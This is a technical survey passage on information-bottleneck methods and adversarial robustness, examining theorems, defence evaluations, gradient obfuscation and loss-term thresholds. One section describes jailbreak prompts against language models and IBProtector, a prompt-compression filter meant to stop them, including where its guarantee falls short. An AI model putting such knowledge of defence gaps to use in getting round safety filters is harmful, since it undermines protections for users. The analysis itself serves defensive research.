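A more basic restriction is that the theorem, as written, fixes δ before averaging over inputs, so it covers only attackers who apply the same perturbation to every image. Suppose there are 1,000 possible perturbations and each image is vulnerable to exactly one, with images divided evenly among them. Any fixed perturbation changes the output on 0.1% of images, but an attacker who chooses a perturbation for each image succeeds every time.

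Both theorems also make conflicting assumptions about kernels. They require the kernel's functions to approximate any continuous network arbitrarily closely and to stay below a common size limit. The full set of functions has no size limit, because multiplying any of them by a number gives another function of the same kernel. A set with limited norm contains only functions that vary slowly, so it cannot approximate every continuous network that closely.

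The earlier decimal-digit example shows the consequence. When Z is the fourth digit, HSIC is below one ten-millionth. A score that is 1 for digits of 5 or more and 0 otherwise has a variance of 0.25. The first theorem could hold here only with a constant below 0.0000004, and later digits push it closer to zero. (The theorem asks for a continuous score, but a steep continuous version has almost the same variance.)

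### Penalising sensitivity as well as information

Pensia and colleagues take the blindness of mutual information to distance as their starting point. Their robust information bottleneck chooses the encoder that minimises

−I(Z;Y) + γ I(X;Z) + β Φ(Z|X),

where Φ is the Fisher information introduced earlier, the average rate at which the distribution of codes changes as the input moves. The weights γ and β set the price of information and of sensitivity. Fisher information has its own data processing inequality, Φ(Ŷ|X) ≤ Φ(Z|X), so no decoder can make the prediction more sensitive to the input than the code already is.

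When X and Y are jointly Gaussian, they prove that the best code is a linear function of X plus Gaussian noise. For a single input with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with Y, let v be the share of the input's variance that remains unknown after seeing Z. The best code minimises

½ ln(1 + s v) − (γ/2) ln v + β/(σ² v), with s = ρ²/(1 − ρ²).

This corrects a slip in the first term of the printed formula. The three terms are the remaining uncertainty about Y, the price of information and the price of sensitivity. At v = 1 the code ignores the input. Differentiating at that point shows that the best code uses the input only if

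ρ² > γ + 2β/σ².

With β = 0, this is the ordinary bottleneck, which depends only on the correlation. The extra term removes inputs that vary little, because a small perturbation is large compared with their natural range.

Two problems both have ρ = 0.8 and γ = 0.3, but the input's standard deviation is 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The ordinary bottleneck keeps 0.71 nats about the input in both, yet the Fisher information Φ is 3.1 for the first code and 315 for the second. For a linear code with Gaussian noise of variance 1, the KL divergence between the codes of x and x + δ is exactly Φδ²/2, so a shift of 0.1 gives 0.016 nats in the first problem and 1.57 in the second. By Pinsker's inequality, this shift can change the probability of any prediction by at most 0.09 in the first problem and 0.89 in the second.

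At β = 0.01, the threshold in the first problem is 0.32, below ρ² = 0.64, and the best code keeps 0.57 nats with a Fisher information of 2.1. In the second problem, the threshold is 2.3, so the best code discards the input altogether.

They also solve a version that measures accuracy by squared error instead of I(Z;Y). Its solution is simpler when all inputs are independent with the same variance. In that case, it depends on the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on of the product of the cross-covariance matrix of X and Y and its transpose. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly X and Y vary together along one independent direction. The code gives direction i a signal-to-noise ratio of √(λᵢ/β) − 1 and drops it if λᵢ is below β. For example, eigenvalues of 0.64 and 0.04 give ratios of 7 and 1 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.16, the first ratio falls to 1 and the second direction is dropped.

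In the linear Gaussian case, sensitivity is the same at every input and the limit holds for a perturbation of any size. Neither is true of a general network. The guarantee on the share of safe inputs, described earlier, holds only for small perturbations. In the earlier example, the perturbation lowered the guaranteed share by 4 percentage points. One five times as long would lower it by 100 points, leaving no guarantee.

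### How far information can fall under attack

The general theorem of Zhu and colleagues, described earlier, shows that robustness requires high worst-case mutual information. It is informative only when the number of classes is large compared with that information. Its lower bound on adversarial error is never positive for two classes, and for 1,000 classes it is positive only when the information is below ln 500, or 6.2 nats.

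They prove a sharper result for a simple model. The data come from two equally common Gaussian classes placed symmetrically around the origin, and the representation is a single bit that records which side of a hyperplane through the origin the input falls on. They define the representation's vulnerability as the largest drop in mutual information an attacker can cause by moving each input by at most ε. They compare this vulnerability with the adversarial gap, which is the extra error the attacker causes in the best classifier built on the representation.

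Every code of this type has I(X;Z) = ln 2, whichever line it uses, so mutual information is the same for robust and fragile lines. The vulnerability, which is how far an attacker can lower that information, does differ between them. The attacker lowers it by pushing inputs near the line to one side, which makes the bit unbalanced. If a share m of all inputs can cross in one direction, the information falls to the entropy of a coin with probability 1/2 − m. The adversarial gap lies between m and 2m, since some of the inputs near the line were already on the wrong side. A vulnerability of 0.02 nats corresponds to m = 0.1, so the attacker adds between 10 and 20 percentage points of error. The printed theorem has its upper and lower limits swapped, but the corrected version guarantees that, in this model, low vulnerability implies a small adversarial gap.

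Zhang and colleagues extend the worst-case approach to a representation that must also hide a private attribute U. Their robustness theorem states that the adversarial error is at least

(vulnerability given U − I(X;Z|U)) / ln 2.

The vulnerability is the largest drop in I(X;Z|U) under attack. Mutual information can't be negative, so the drop is at most I(X;Z|U). The lower limit is therefore never positive, so the theorem rules nothing out.

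Their trade-off between privacy and accuracy is more informative. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of the other have label 1, and Z completely hides which group a person belongs to. Any classifier built on Z must then predict label 1 equally often in both groups, so its error rates in the two groups add up to at least 0.2. The general theorem allows for imperfect hiding by subtracting from this bound a term that grows with the accuracy of the best attacker at guessing the group from Z. It assumes codes of bounded length and a classifier whose output cannot change too fast as the code changes.

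The printed formula is too strong because its left side is the overall error rate instead of the sum of the groups' error rates. If the label equals the attribute and the groups are the same size, a constant code hides the attribute perfectly and has an error rate of 50%, while the formula requires 100%. The paper states the same limit for adversarial error, with the attribute-guessing attacker reading the codes of perturbed inputs. Both forms describe how hiding the attribute can force errors, but neither shows that any representation resists attack.

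### A ceiling for robot policies

Vision-language-action models take a camera image and a written instruction and output a robot's next movement. In *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, Tai (2026) proves an upper limit for them. Let A\* be the expert's action, A the model's action on the clean image X, and Ã its action on the attacked image X̃ = X + δ. Then

I(A\*;A) + [I(A;Ã) − I(A;δ)] ≤ H(A\*) + I(X;X̃).

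Tai calls the first term capability and the bracket robustness. The proof bounds capability by H(A\*), then applies the data processing inequality twice to get I(A;Ã) ≤ I(X;X̃), because each action depends only on its own image. Subtracting I(A;δ) cannot increase the left side. The theorem assumes a finite set of actions, as in a model that outputs discrete tokens, and allows any attacker.

The result limits how good a model can be, so it can't show that any particular model is robust. It adds two separate limits, so it also doesn't prove a trade-off, despite the paper's title. Tai gives an example that reaches both limits at once, in which the correct action is to copy the input, the model does so, and the perturbation is independent of the input.

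For the model OpenVLA on simulated manipulation tasks, with an attack of 8/255 per pixel value, the estimated budget on the right-hand side is 3,927 nats. Measured capability and robustness together use about 8 nats, or 0.2% of it. Using the information between the encoder's outputs instead of the images reduces the budget to between 86 and 142 nats, depending on the task suite, and measured capability alone uses 5% to 9% of that. This tighter budget depends on the particular encoder and attack, so it no longer applies to every model.

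The robustness term is also a doubtful measure of robust behaviour. It stayed at about 1.3 nats as the attack grew from 2/255 to 16/255, although earlier work cited by Tai found that a 16/255 attack cuts the model's task success from 95% to under 5%. Mutual information between two actions is high whenever one predicts the other, even if the two are always opposite. For example, one fixed perturbation might make a robot turn left whenever it should turn right, and right whenever it should turn left. If the two turns are equally common, the robustness term takes its maximum value of 0.693 nats, even though the robot is always wrong.

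### The theorems side by side

| Theorem | Attacker covered | Extra assumptions | Informative or vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation bound (Kawaguchi and colleagues) | None; new data from the same distribution | Bounded loss, finite inputs and encoders, little information in the encoder about its training set | Informative about generalisation if the encoder holds far less than one nat per training example |
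| InfoBERT bound (Wang and colleagues) | Random choice among allowed word substitutions | Deterministic encoder, finite set of codes | Vacuous once a sentence has as many allowed rewrites as there are labels |
| HBaR bound (Wang and colleagues) | One small perturbation shared by all inputs | Gaussian inputs, one output score, conflicting conditions on the kernels | No usable number at realistic perturbation sizes |
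| Fisher information, general network (Pensia and colleagues) | Any small Euclidean perturbation, for a share of inputs | Noisy encoder that changes smoothly, low average sensitivity | Informative for small perturbations, vacuous for larger ones |
| Fisher information, linear Gaussian code (Pensia and colleagues) | Euclidean perturbation of any size, at every input | Linear encoder with fixed Gaussian noise | Informative if the encoder's weights are small |
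| Worst-case information, general (Zhu and colleagues) | Any perturbation of limited size | Equally common classes | Gives only a minimum error; vacuous for two classes |
| Vulnerability, two Gaussian classes (Zhu and colleagues) | Any perturbation of limited size | One-bit linear code | Informative in this model |
| Robustness with privacy (Zhang and colleagues) | Perturbation of limited size | Two-class task, binary private attribute | Always vacuous |
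| Privacy trade-off (Zhang and colleagues) | Anyone who reads the code to guess the attribute | Bounded code, slowly changing classifier | Informative when the attribute predicts the label, but only as a minimum error |
| Capability and robustness ceiling (Tai) | Any perturbation | Finite set of actions | True for every model; measured values use about 0.2% of the budget |

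## Do models trained with an information bottleneck resist attacks?

A bottleneck on its own gives little resistance to strong attacks. Early papers reported large gains, but much of the improvement disappeared when researchers searched harder for adversarial images. Several later defences combine a bottleneck term with adversarial training, in which the network trains on images that an attack has just perturbed. In the strictest test of this combination, the bottleneck term added less than one percentage point of accuracy under attack.

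### The early claims

Alemi and colleagues tested the variational bottleneck against two attacks in 2016. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how the classifier's loss changes with each pixel, then shifts every pixel by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. The other attack searches over many steps for the smallest Euclidean change that produces a wrong label. On 1,000 MNIST digits, the second attack made an ordinary network misclassify every image, while bottleneck networks did significantly better over a broad range of β.

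Networks with β close to zero, which hardly compress, also showed what Alemi and colleagues call a surprising level of robustness. This already counted against compression as the explanation. They attribute the robustness to their classifier being approximately quadratic, since quadratic classifiers can be more robust than linear ones.

One ImageNet experiment put a bottleneck on top of features from a pre-trained network. The resulting network kept about 45 bits (31 nats) per photograph and classified 80.1% of photographs correctly, compared with 78.8% for the same design without a bottleneck. The attacker tried to make each network label 30 photographs as a soccer ball. The attack succeeded on all 30 for the networks without a bottleneck, but on only 17 for the bottleneck network. It still changed the label on the other 13, so the bottleneck network classified none of the 30 correctly.

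The attack also needed larger changes on the bottleneck network, with an average Euclidean length of 43.3, compared with 6.5 on the same design without a bottleneck. Small harmful changes may not have existed, or the search may have failed to find them.

Ian Fischer, one of Alemi's co-authors on the variational bottleneck, introduced a second version, the conditional entropy bottleneck, which penalises I(X;Z|Y), the input information left in Z once the label is known. The encoder outputs a mean μ(x) and adds noise of variance 1, and each label y has its own Gaussian reference distribution with a learned mean μ_y and variance 1. The penalty for one image is therefore

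e^(−ρ) × ‖μ(x) − μ_y‖²/2,

which pulls the codes of all images with the same label towards one point. A lower ρ means stronger compression. The weight is 0.05 at ρ = 3 and 0.37 at ρ = 1.

According to *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021), Fischer and Alemi found in 2020 that networks trained with an information bottleneck could outperform adversarially trained ones under projected gradient descent (PGD), with no loss of accuracy on clean images. PGD is an attack that starts from a random point within the allowed range and takes many small gradient steps without leaving it. The result was striking because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images.

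Kirsch and colleagues tested how the amount of compression affects robustness. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with the squared-length penalty described earlier. They ran four gradient-based attacks, counted an image as robust only if the network withstood all four, and averaged the results over perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.1. Robustness was highest at intermediate compression. With too much compression, accuracy on clean images also fell, as expected, since an accurate classifier needs a minimum amount of information. With too little, clean accuracy stayed high but robustness was lower.

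### Gradient obfuscation

All these results depend on attacks that follow gradients, and a network can defeat such an attack without being robust. Suppose someone multiplies the final scores of an ordinary classifier by a million. Every prediction stays the same, so every adversarial image that fooled the old classifier fools the new one. But the loss on a correctly classified image is so close to zero that a computer rounds it and its gradient to exactly zero, and FGSM has no direction to follow. This is an extreme case of gradient obfuscation, in which adversarial inputs still exist but the gradients don't lead an attacker to them.

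Korshunova and colleagues point out that earlier work on bottleneck models had not checked for gradient obfuscation, which their own study did. Alexander Alemi, who co-wrote the study, had previously introduced the variational bottleneck.

They began with MNIST and the original design, training ten networks at each value of β. All of them classified between 98.2% and 98.9% of clean images correctly. Under FGSM the bottleneck networks again did much better than ordinary ones, though the best β was 0.01 instead of the 0.1 that Alemi and colleagues had reported. At ε = 0.5, some bottleneck networks did better than the roughly 10% expected from guessing, which showed that FGSM was not finding the strongest adversarial images. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker who can change each value by 0.5 can turn every image into the same solid grey, and no classifier should then do better than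 guessing.

They then ran PGD for 40 steps at ε = 0.2 from several random starting points, counting the network as wrong on an input if any run succeeded. Accuracy fell towards zero as the number of restarts grew. When the loss landscape is smooth, one or two starts find most of the successful attacks, so a large effect from restarts is another sign of obfuscation. At ε = 0.1, with enough restarts, the bottleneck networks were less robust than the ordinary baseline.

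The CIFAR-10 tests of the conditional entropy bottleneck allowed perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Under a single run of 20-step PGD, some baseline networks with no defence beat the 45.8% that an adversarially trained network had scored in earlier work, which is implausible. As before, restarts significantly lowered the bottleneck networks' accuracy.

The strongest test combined three attacks, each with 5 or 10 restarts and 100 or 200 steps, using different loss functions so that a flat cross-entropy loss could not protect the network. The ordinary networks' accuracy fell to 0%. The best bottleneck network kept 15.8% accuracy, and others with the same settings but a different random seed did worse. All networks in the comparison had clean accuracy above 90%. The comparison excluded runs that collapsed to random guessing, which happened mainly under the strongest compression.

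Plots of the loss around test images support the diagnosis. The best bottleneck network's cross-entropy loss was nearly flat there, whereas adversarially trained networks typically have smooth slopes. The bottleneck loss also does not penalise errors on perturbed images, so training can place the boundary between classes close to the data.

Two small artificial problems separate the effect of the objective from that of training. In one, the sign of a feature x₁ always matches the label, while the sign of x₂ matches it 90% of the time. The values of x₁ range from −10 to 10 and those of x₂ only from −1 to 1, so x₁ is also much harder to attack. The best code under the objective keeps only the sign of x₁, but the trained bottleneck network also used x₂, and shifting x₂ by 1 against the label fooled it. In this problem, training failed to find the robust solution that the objective favoured.

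The other problem has one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time and 100 weak Gaussian features, each with variance 1 and a mean of 0.3 or −0.3 depending on the label. Korshunova and colleagues expected compression to favour the strong feature, because an attacker can reverse the weak ones by shifting each by 0.6. But the sign of the weak features' sum matches the label 99.9% of the time. It holds 0.68 nats of information about the label, compared with 0.49 for the strong feature, so an information objective that can keep only one of these two bits should keep the sign, which is easier to attack. In their experiment, the bottleneck network was more robust than a linear classifier, but only when it sampled its code at random during the test.

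They conclude that a bottleneck alone is not a strong defence, and that their experiments don't settle whether it helps at all compared with an undefended network. The 15.8% suggests some gain, but the results varied widely between seeds, and some of that variation may come from attacks that still failed.

Researchers also disagree about whether the same KL penalty makes variational autoencoders robust. Korshunova and colleagues cite one group that found models with stronger penalties more robust and another that challenged the claim with different measures. A third group attributes the models' weakness to the training objective, which does not control how the encoder treats inputs outside the training data. The attack in the earlier digit example used the same gap.

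### Does measured information track robustness?

Kirsch and colleagues found that networks with similar information measurements can differ in robustness, which would be surprising if compression caused robustness. They compared their squared-length penalty with weight decay, which penalises large weights. During training, both kinds of network followed similar paths on a plot of estimated input information against label information. The squared-length penalty made the networks more robust than an unregularised baseline, while weight decay made them less robust.

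Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, report that the standard complexity term, the estimated I(X;Z), does not track how vulnerable a network is to attack. They propose a replacement based on synergy, the information that features provide only in combination. For example, if the label is 1 exactly when two fair bits differ, each bit alone gives no information about the label but both together determine it, so all 0.693 nats of label information are synergy. Their complexity term measures how far the inputs combine in this way to produce correct outputs, and they report that it does track vulnerability.

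This is evidence against using I(X;Z) to gauge robustness, but it depends on an estimator. The true value is constant or infinite in a deterministic network, so Westphal and colleagues sort each network's activations into bins and estimate information from the counts. They chose binning because it is fast enough to run throughout training, but acknowledge that it can introduce substantial errors. Even if a new measure were reliable, their experiments would show only that it correlates with the results of the attacks they ran.

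### Adding a bottleneck to adversarial training

*IB-RAR* (Xu, Perin and Picek, 2023) adds two terms to the usual loss, one to lower the dependence between the input and the network's layers and one to raise the dependence between the layers and the label. Both terms use HSIC, a kernel measure of dependence that can be tiny even when mutual information is large. The method also removes the 5% of channels in the last convolutional layer that depend least on the label.

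The ablation, run without adversarial training, shows what each part contributes. The figures are accuracy percentages on CIFAR-10, for clean images and under ten-step PGD at 8/255.

| Training loss | VGG16, clean | VGG16, PGD | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 90.0 | 0.1 | 92.2 | 0.0 |
| With the input-compression term | 41.7 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| With the label term | 91.5 | 0.1 | 92.8 | 0.0 |
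| With both terms | 92.0 | 12.4 | 93.3 | 3.9 |
| With both terms and channel removal | 91.5 | 35.9 | 93.1 | 5.4 |

Compression alone greatly reduced VGG16's accuracy on clean images and gave it almost no resistance to the attack. ResNet-18 fell to 10%, the score it would get by always guessing the same class. An attack can't change such a guess, but only because the guess ignores the image. Removing channels gave the largest gain, but the gain was large on only one of the two networks.

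Xu and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, one that exploits knowledge of the defence. It runs PGD on their full training loss instead of the cross-entropy. Ten steps cut the VGG16 network's accuracy from 35.9% to 15.4%. With 100 steps accuracy was higher, at 22.6%, although a longer search should do at least as much damage. The attack was therefore probably not converging, and a better one might lower accuracy further.

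With adversarial training, the gains were smaller but held up better. On VGG16, the extra terms and channel removal raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 42.0% to 44.6%, and the adaptive attack was weaker than the ordinary one. When added to three forms of adversarial training, the method raised accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points across five attacks and all the networks tested.

Two features of the evaluation make that average less convincing. First, one of the five attacks barely worked on ResNet-18. It left an adversarially trained network at 74.1% accuracy, almost its clean accuracy of 75.1%, while PGD cut it to 45.2%. Second, the largest improvements came on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, where the baseline was poor. Adversarial training alone scored 9.7% under PGD, and the method raised this to 16.6%. In a later comparison by Takahashi and colleagues,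 ordinary adversarial training scored 31.3% under PGD on the same data set. Xu and colleagues also did not use AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks that needs little tuning.

Takahashi and colleagues train a small student network to imitate a large, adversarially trained teacher network. Their method builds on a 2023 method by Kuang and colleagues and adds a second teacher trained only on clean images. The earlier method treats one of its loss terms as the compression part of the information bottleneck. This term is a weighted squared difference between the student's and teacher's internal features on adversarial images. It measures how similar the student is to the teacher, not how much information the features hold about the input. A student that matched the teacher's features exactly would therefore hold just as much input information as the teacher.

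The table gives the percentage of images correct, with the last two columns under AutoAttack.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.4 | 47.8 | 25.5 |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 83.5 | 49.8 | 24.9 |
| HBaR, a kernel bottleneck | 85.1 | 49.8 | 25.3 |
| InfoAT, another bottleneck method | 84.0 | 49.8 | 25.5 |
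| RSLAD, distillation without a bottleneck term | 83.4 | 51.5 | 28.4 |
| Bottleneck distillation, one teacher | 83.6 | 51.8 | 29.0 |
| Bottleneck distillation, two teachers | 84.0 | 51.9 | 28.8 |

Two-teacher bottleneck distillation beats plain adversarial training by 4.1 points on CIFAR-10, but distillation without a bottleneck term already gains 3.7 of those points. The remaining 0.4 is about as much as small changes in settings can shift the score. Moving the weight on adversarial images from 0.85 to 0.95 changed the one-teacher method's score by 0.3 points. Removing the module that weights the feature-matching term raised the one-teacher method's score by 0.1 and lowered the two-teacher method's by 0.5. HBaR and InfoAT do no better than TRADES on CIFAR-10 and at most 0.6 points better on CIFAR-100.

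Takahashi and colleagues cite research that identifies adversarial training as the source of robustness and distillation as an efficient way to transfer it, and the table is consistent with this. They did not design an adaptive attack, but that matters less here than it would for a bottleneck alone, because AutoAttack is a strong test and the comparison methods were tested with it too.

### Recent defences without adversarial training

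*Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports much larger gains. In a spiking network, a neuron sends a pulse only when its accumulated input passes a threshold. The method, SCIB, uses the same kind of class-specific reference distribution as the conditional entropy bottleneck but also learns the variances. On CIFAR-10 with four time steps, accuracy under seven-step PGD at 8/255 was 0.02% for an ordinary spiking network and 26.7% for the SCIB network. SCIB lowered clean accuracy from 92.9% to 89.7%. With eight time steps, its accuracy under attack was 16.1%.

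A threshold makes the network's true gradient zero almost everywhere, so an attacker has to substitute a smooth approximation, and an attack may fail because that approximation is poor. The evaluation passes one basic check, since the iterative attacks did more damage than FGSM. However, it includes no adaptive attack, AutoAttack or adversarially trained baseline, and seven steps is short for an iterative attack. The paper describes the gains as a by-product of compression, not as evidence that SCIB beats adversarial training.

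The results on random noise are more modest, but easier to trust because the test doesn't require a search for the worst case. With strong Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 78.5% without a bottleneck, 81.4% with an ordinary variational bottleneck and 81.8% with SCIB. When the noise acted inside the neurons, accuracy at every noise level tested fell steadily as the compression weight rose from 0.2 to 1.

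A bottleneck can also make a network more fragile if the training labels are wrong. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?*, replaced half of the CIFAR-10 labels with random errors. An ordinary network reached 79.4% accuracy, while a variational bottleneck with β = 0.01 reached only 10%. With 40% of labels wrong in a systematic pattern, the accuracies were 77.8% and 73.8%. The objective rewards information about whatever labels the training data contain, including the wrong ones.

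Their alternative, LaT-IB, uses two encoders, one intended for the correct labels and one for the errors, and penalises the information the two share. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with human labelling mistakes and perturbed the test images with FGSM. With the cleaner set of labels, LaT-IB scored 69.4% at ε = 0.05 and 49.6% at ε = 0.2, compared with 52.3% and 36.6% for the variational bottleneck.

The scores at ε = 0.2 are a warning sign like those Korshunova and colleagues found. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this perturbation is more than six times the 8/255 at which the best adversarially trained networks in the earlier table score about 52% under AutoAttack. A network with no adversarial training is unlikely to withstand it half the time, and FGSM is the weakest of the usual attacks. Huang and colleagues did not report an iterative or adaptive attack in this test. All of their comparison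 methods also contained a bottleneck, so the test cannot show what the bottleneck adds. Their evidence is much stronger on label errors, where LaT-IB reached 88.0% with the noisiest human labels, compared with 73.8% for the variational bottleneck.

### Compressing prompts to stop jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that leads a language model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a filter, IBProtector, that compresses the prompt before the target model reads it and leaves that model unchanged. A small language model assigns each token a probability π of being kept. The filter then randomly keeps or drops each token according to its π, replacing each dropped token with a full stop.

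The filter trains on a loss with three parts. The first rewards filtered prompts that lead the target model to give the expected response, with probabilities close to those it gives for the full prompt. The second is meant to keep the filtered prompt short, and the third discourages fragments. Filtering is intended to keep the parts of a jailbreak that reveal its harmful purpose and remove the disguise, so that the target model recognises the request and refuses it.

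The compression part does not limit the information in the filtered prompt. Liu and colleagues start from a valid upper bound on I(X;X_sub), where X_sub is the filtered prompt, but the loss they compute compares only the pattern of kept and dropped tokens with a fixed random pattern. For each token it is

π ln(π/r) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − r)),

with r = 0.5 by default. If the filter keeps each token with probability 0.5, the loss is zero, yet half the tokens get through unchanged. For a prompt of 20 tokens, each equally likely to be any of 1,000 words, that is about 69 nats. Keeping every token and dropping every token both cost 0.693 nats per token, so the loss does not even favour the shorter prompt. What it does bound is the information that the choice of dropped tokens carries about the prompt.

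Liu and colleagues tested the IBProtector filter on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, with the open models LLaMA-2 and Vicuna. They used one automated attack that rewrites the whole prompt and one that optimises a string of tokens. They report that IBProtector blocks both attacks significantly better than existing defences and transfers to attacks and models it did not train on. They also report no substantial loss in the models' ability to answer harmless requests, which they checked with 230 ordinary questions. They tested adaptive attacks as well. Both models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

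Liu and colleagues list an objective and experimental results as IBProtector's contributions, but no bound on how often a jailbreak succeeds. They contrast it with defences that can give a verifiable guarantee by erasing parts of a prompt in every possible way and checking each version with a safety filter. The data processing inequality applies to IBProtector in one respect: the target model receives only the filtered prompt and cannot recover what the filter removed. But the attacker chooses the prompt before it is filtered, and a jailbreak succeeds if the filter keeps enough of it and the target model then complies. Preventing that would require a limit on the model's response to every filtered prompt, and the loss is only an average over the training prompts.

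## How can an added loss term undo the argument?

With an added loss term, training can succeed without producing a low I(X;Z). The data processing inequality still guarantees that I(X;Ŷ) ≤ I(X;Z) as long as Z is the only path from the input to the prediction, whether the weights are random, trained or altered by an attacker. The step from a low I(X;Z) to a robust model was unsound even without an added term, and some added terms are meant to repair it.

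### A threshold in the simplest case

Let X be a standard Gaussian number, and let the encoder compute Z = aX + ε, where ε is independent standard Gaussian noise. Training chooses only the gain a. The information is I(X;Z) = ½ ln(1 + a²), so a network that minimises it sets a = 0. Now add a reconstruction loss with weight λ. The best reconstruction of X from Z has a mean squared error of 1/(1 + a²), so the total loss is

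½ ln(1 + a²) + λ/(1 + a²).

The loss depends on a only through u = 1 + a², which is at least 1. Its derivative with respect to u is 1/(2u) − λ/u², which is zero at u = 2λ. If λ is at most ½, the loss increases as u grows from 1, so the best encoder still has a = 0 and its output does not depend on the input. If λ is larger than ½, the best encoder has u = 2λ and keeps ½ ln(2λ) nats of information about the input.

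| Weight λ | I(X;Z) at the optimum, in nats | Reconstruction error | Lowest total loss | Loss of an encoder that ignores X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 50 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 2.80 | 50 |

At λ = 2, an encoder that ignores X has a loss of 2 and I(X;Z) = 0. The best encoder lowers the loss to 1.19 but raises I(X;Z) to 0.69, so anyone who reads Z can reconstruct X with a quarter of the original squared error.

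Variational autoencoders have the same kind of threshold, past which the encoder sends every input to the same distribution. This is called posterior collapse. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) shows that a linear model with fixed encoder noise collapses completely exactly when the strongest signal in the data is at most √β times the noise level of the decoder. In the example, the signal is 1 and λ corresponds to 1/(2β × noise variance), so the condition is λ ≤ ½. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs* (2023) finds that the threshold β in another solvable model equals the signal strength plus the noise strength. Nonlinear networks behave similarly. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) predicts a threshold of β ≈ 22.15 for a convolutional autoencoder with eight latent values, and above that β the trained loss matched that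 of a collapsed network.

These thresholds all depend on the data, so a defender cannot work them out from the loss formula alone. If the input has several independent Gaussian components and the loss adds up their squared errors, the best code keeps a component only if λ times its variance exceeds ½. The components that vary most therefore leak first as λ grows. With variances of 4, 1 and 0.04 and λ = 2, the code holds 1.39 nats about the first component, 0.69 about the second and nothing about the third. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the same pattern for the Gaussian information bottleneck, where the best code is pure noise until β passes a first critical value and gains dimensions as β passes later ones.

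When λ is slightly above the threshold of ½, each component of the input leaks little information, but the total can be large. At λ = 0.6, a component with variance 1 leaks 0.09 nats, and an input of 3,072 such independent components leaks 280. If the loss averages the squared errors instead of adding them, the threshold rises to 1,536.

The label term of the bottleneck also has a threshold. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, trained bottleneck classifiers to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 after flipping 20% of the labels. With β as the weight on label information, accuracy stayed at chance below β ≈ 3.25 and rose sharply above it. The theoretical threshold is 1/ρ² ≈ 2.78, where ρ = 0.6 is the correlation between the true and flipped labels. With much noisier labels, the threshold reached about 500. A defender therefore has to keep the label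 weight high enough for the model to learn and the reconstruction weight low enough for it to discard information about the input.

### When a low total loss does limit the information

A low total loss can still show that I(X;Z) is low. Suppose training minimises w × P + R, where P is a valid upper bound on I(X;Z), w is its weight, and R is the sum of all other terms. If R cannot be negative, I(X;Z) is at most the total loss divided by w. In the example with λ = 2, the total loss of 1.19 is a valid upper bound on I(X;Z), which is 0.69 nats.

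The bound on mutual information is weak when w is small. With w = 0.001, a total loss of 0.05 allows 50 nats. The bound no longer holds if P is not an upper bound, as when a defender replaces the KL penalty with an MMD loss on the overall distribution of codes, or if R can be negative, as with a gradient ascent term. If the ascent term can subtract at most 1, a total loss of −0.9 with w = 0.001 still allows 100 nats. If nothing limits the ascent term, the total loss gives no bound.

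### Does gradient ascent remove information?

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, use gradient ascent to stop unauthorised use of an image classifier. The classifier should work on one kind of data, the source domain, and fail on another, the auxiliary domain. In its simpler form, their loss is

L_S − min(1, 0.1 × L_A),

where L_S and L_A are the classification losses on the two domains. Their theorem states that if the classification loss rises, I(Z;Y) falls.

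The proof assumes a Markov chain Z → Ŷ → Y. The data processing inequality then gives I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Ŷ;Y), so the proof treats the label information in the prediction as an upper bound on the label information in the representation. But the network computes Ŷ from Z without access to the label, so the chain is Y → X → Z → Ŷ and the inequality runs the other way:

I(Ŷ;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y).

The prediction gives a lower bound, and lowering that bound need not lower the quantity it bounds. The assumed chain could also hold, but only if the prediction kept everything Z contains about the label. That condition excludes by assumption the main worry, that the last layers hide information the earlier layers still contain.

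The proof's next step, that a higher loss lowers I(Ŷ;Y), fails too. Suppose Y is a balanced binary label, Z = Y, and the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.01. The cross-entropy is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, compared with 0.69 for a network that guesses. Z still holds all 0.69 nats of label information, and so does the prediction, because it is always wrong and swapping it gives the correct label. When both labels are equally common and the network is equally accurate on both, the prediction's information is ln 2 − h(accuracy), where h is the binary entropy in nats. It falls as accuracy drops to 50% and rises again below that. The printed proof also gives I(Ŷ;Y) a negative derivative with respect to the joint probability of prediction and label. Taken literally, this means that information rises as correct answers become rarer, which contradicts the theorem.

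The loss pushes the network into this region because the ascent term rewards increases in L_A until it reaches 10 nats, whereas guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3 nats.

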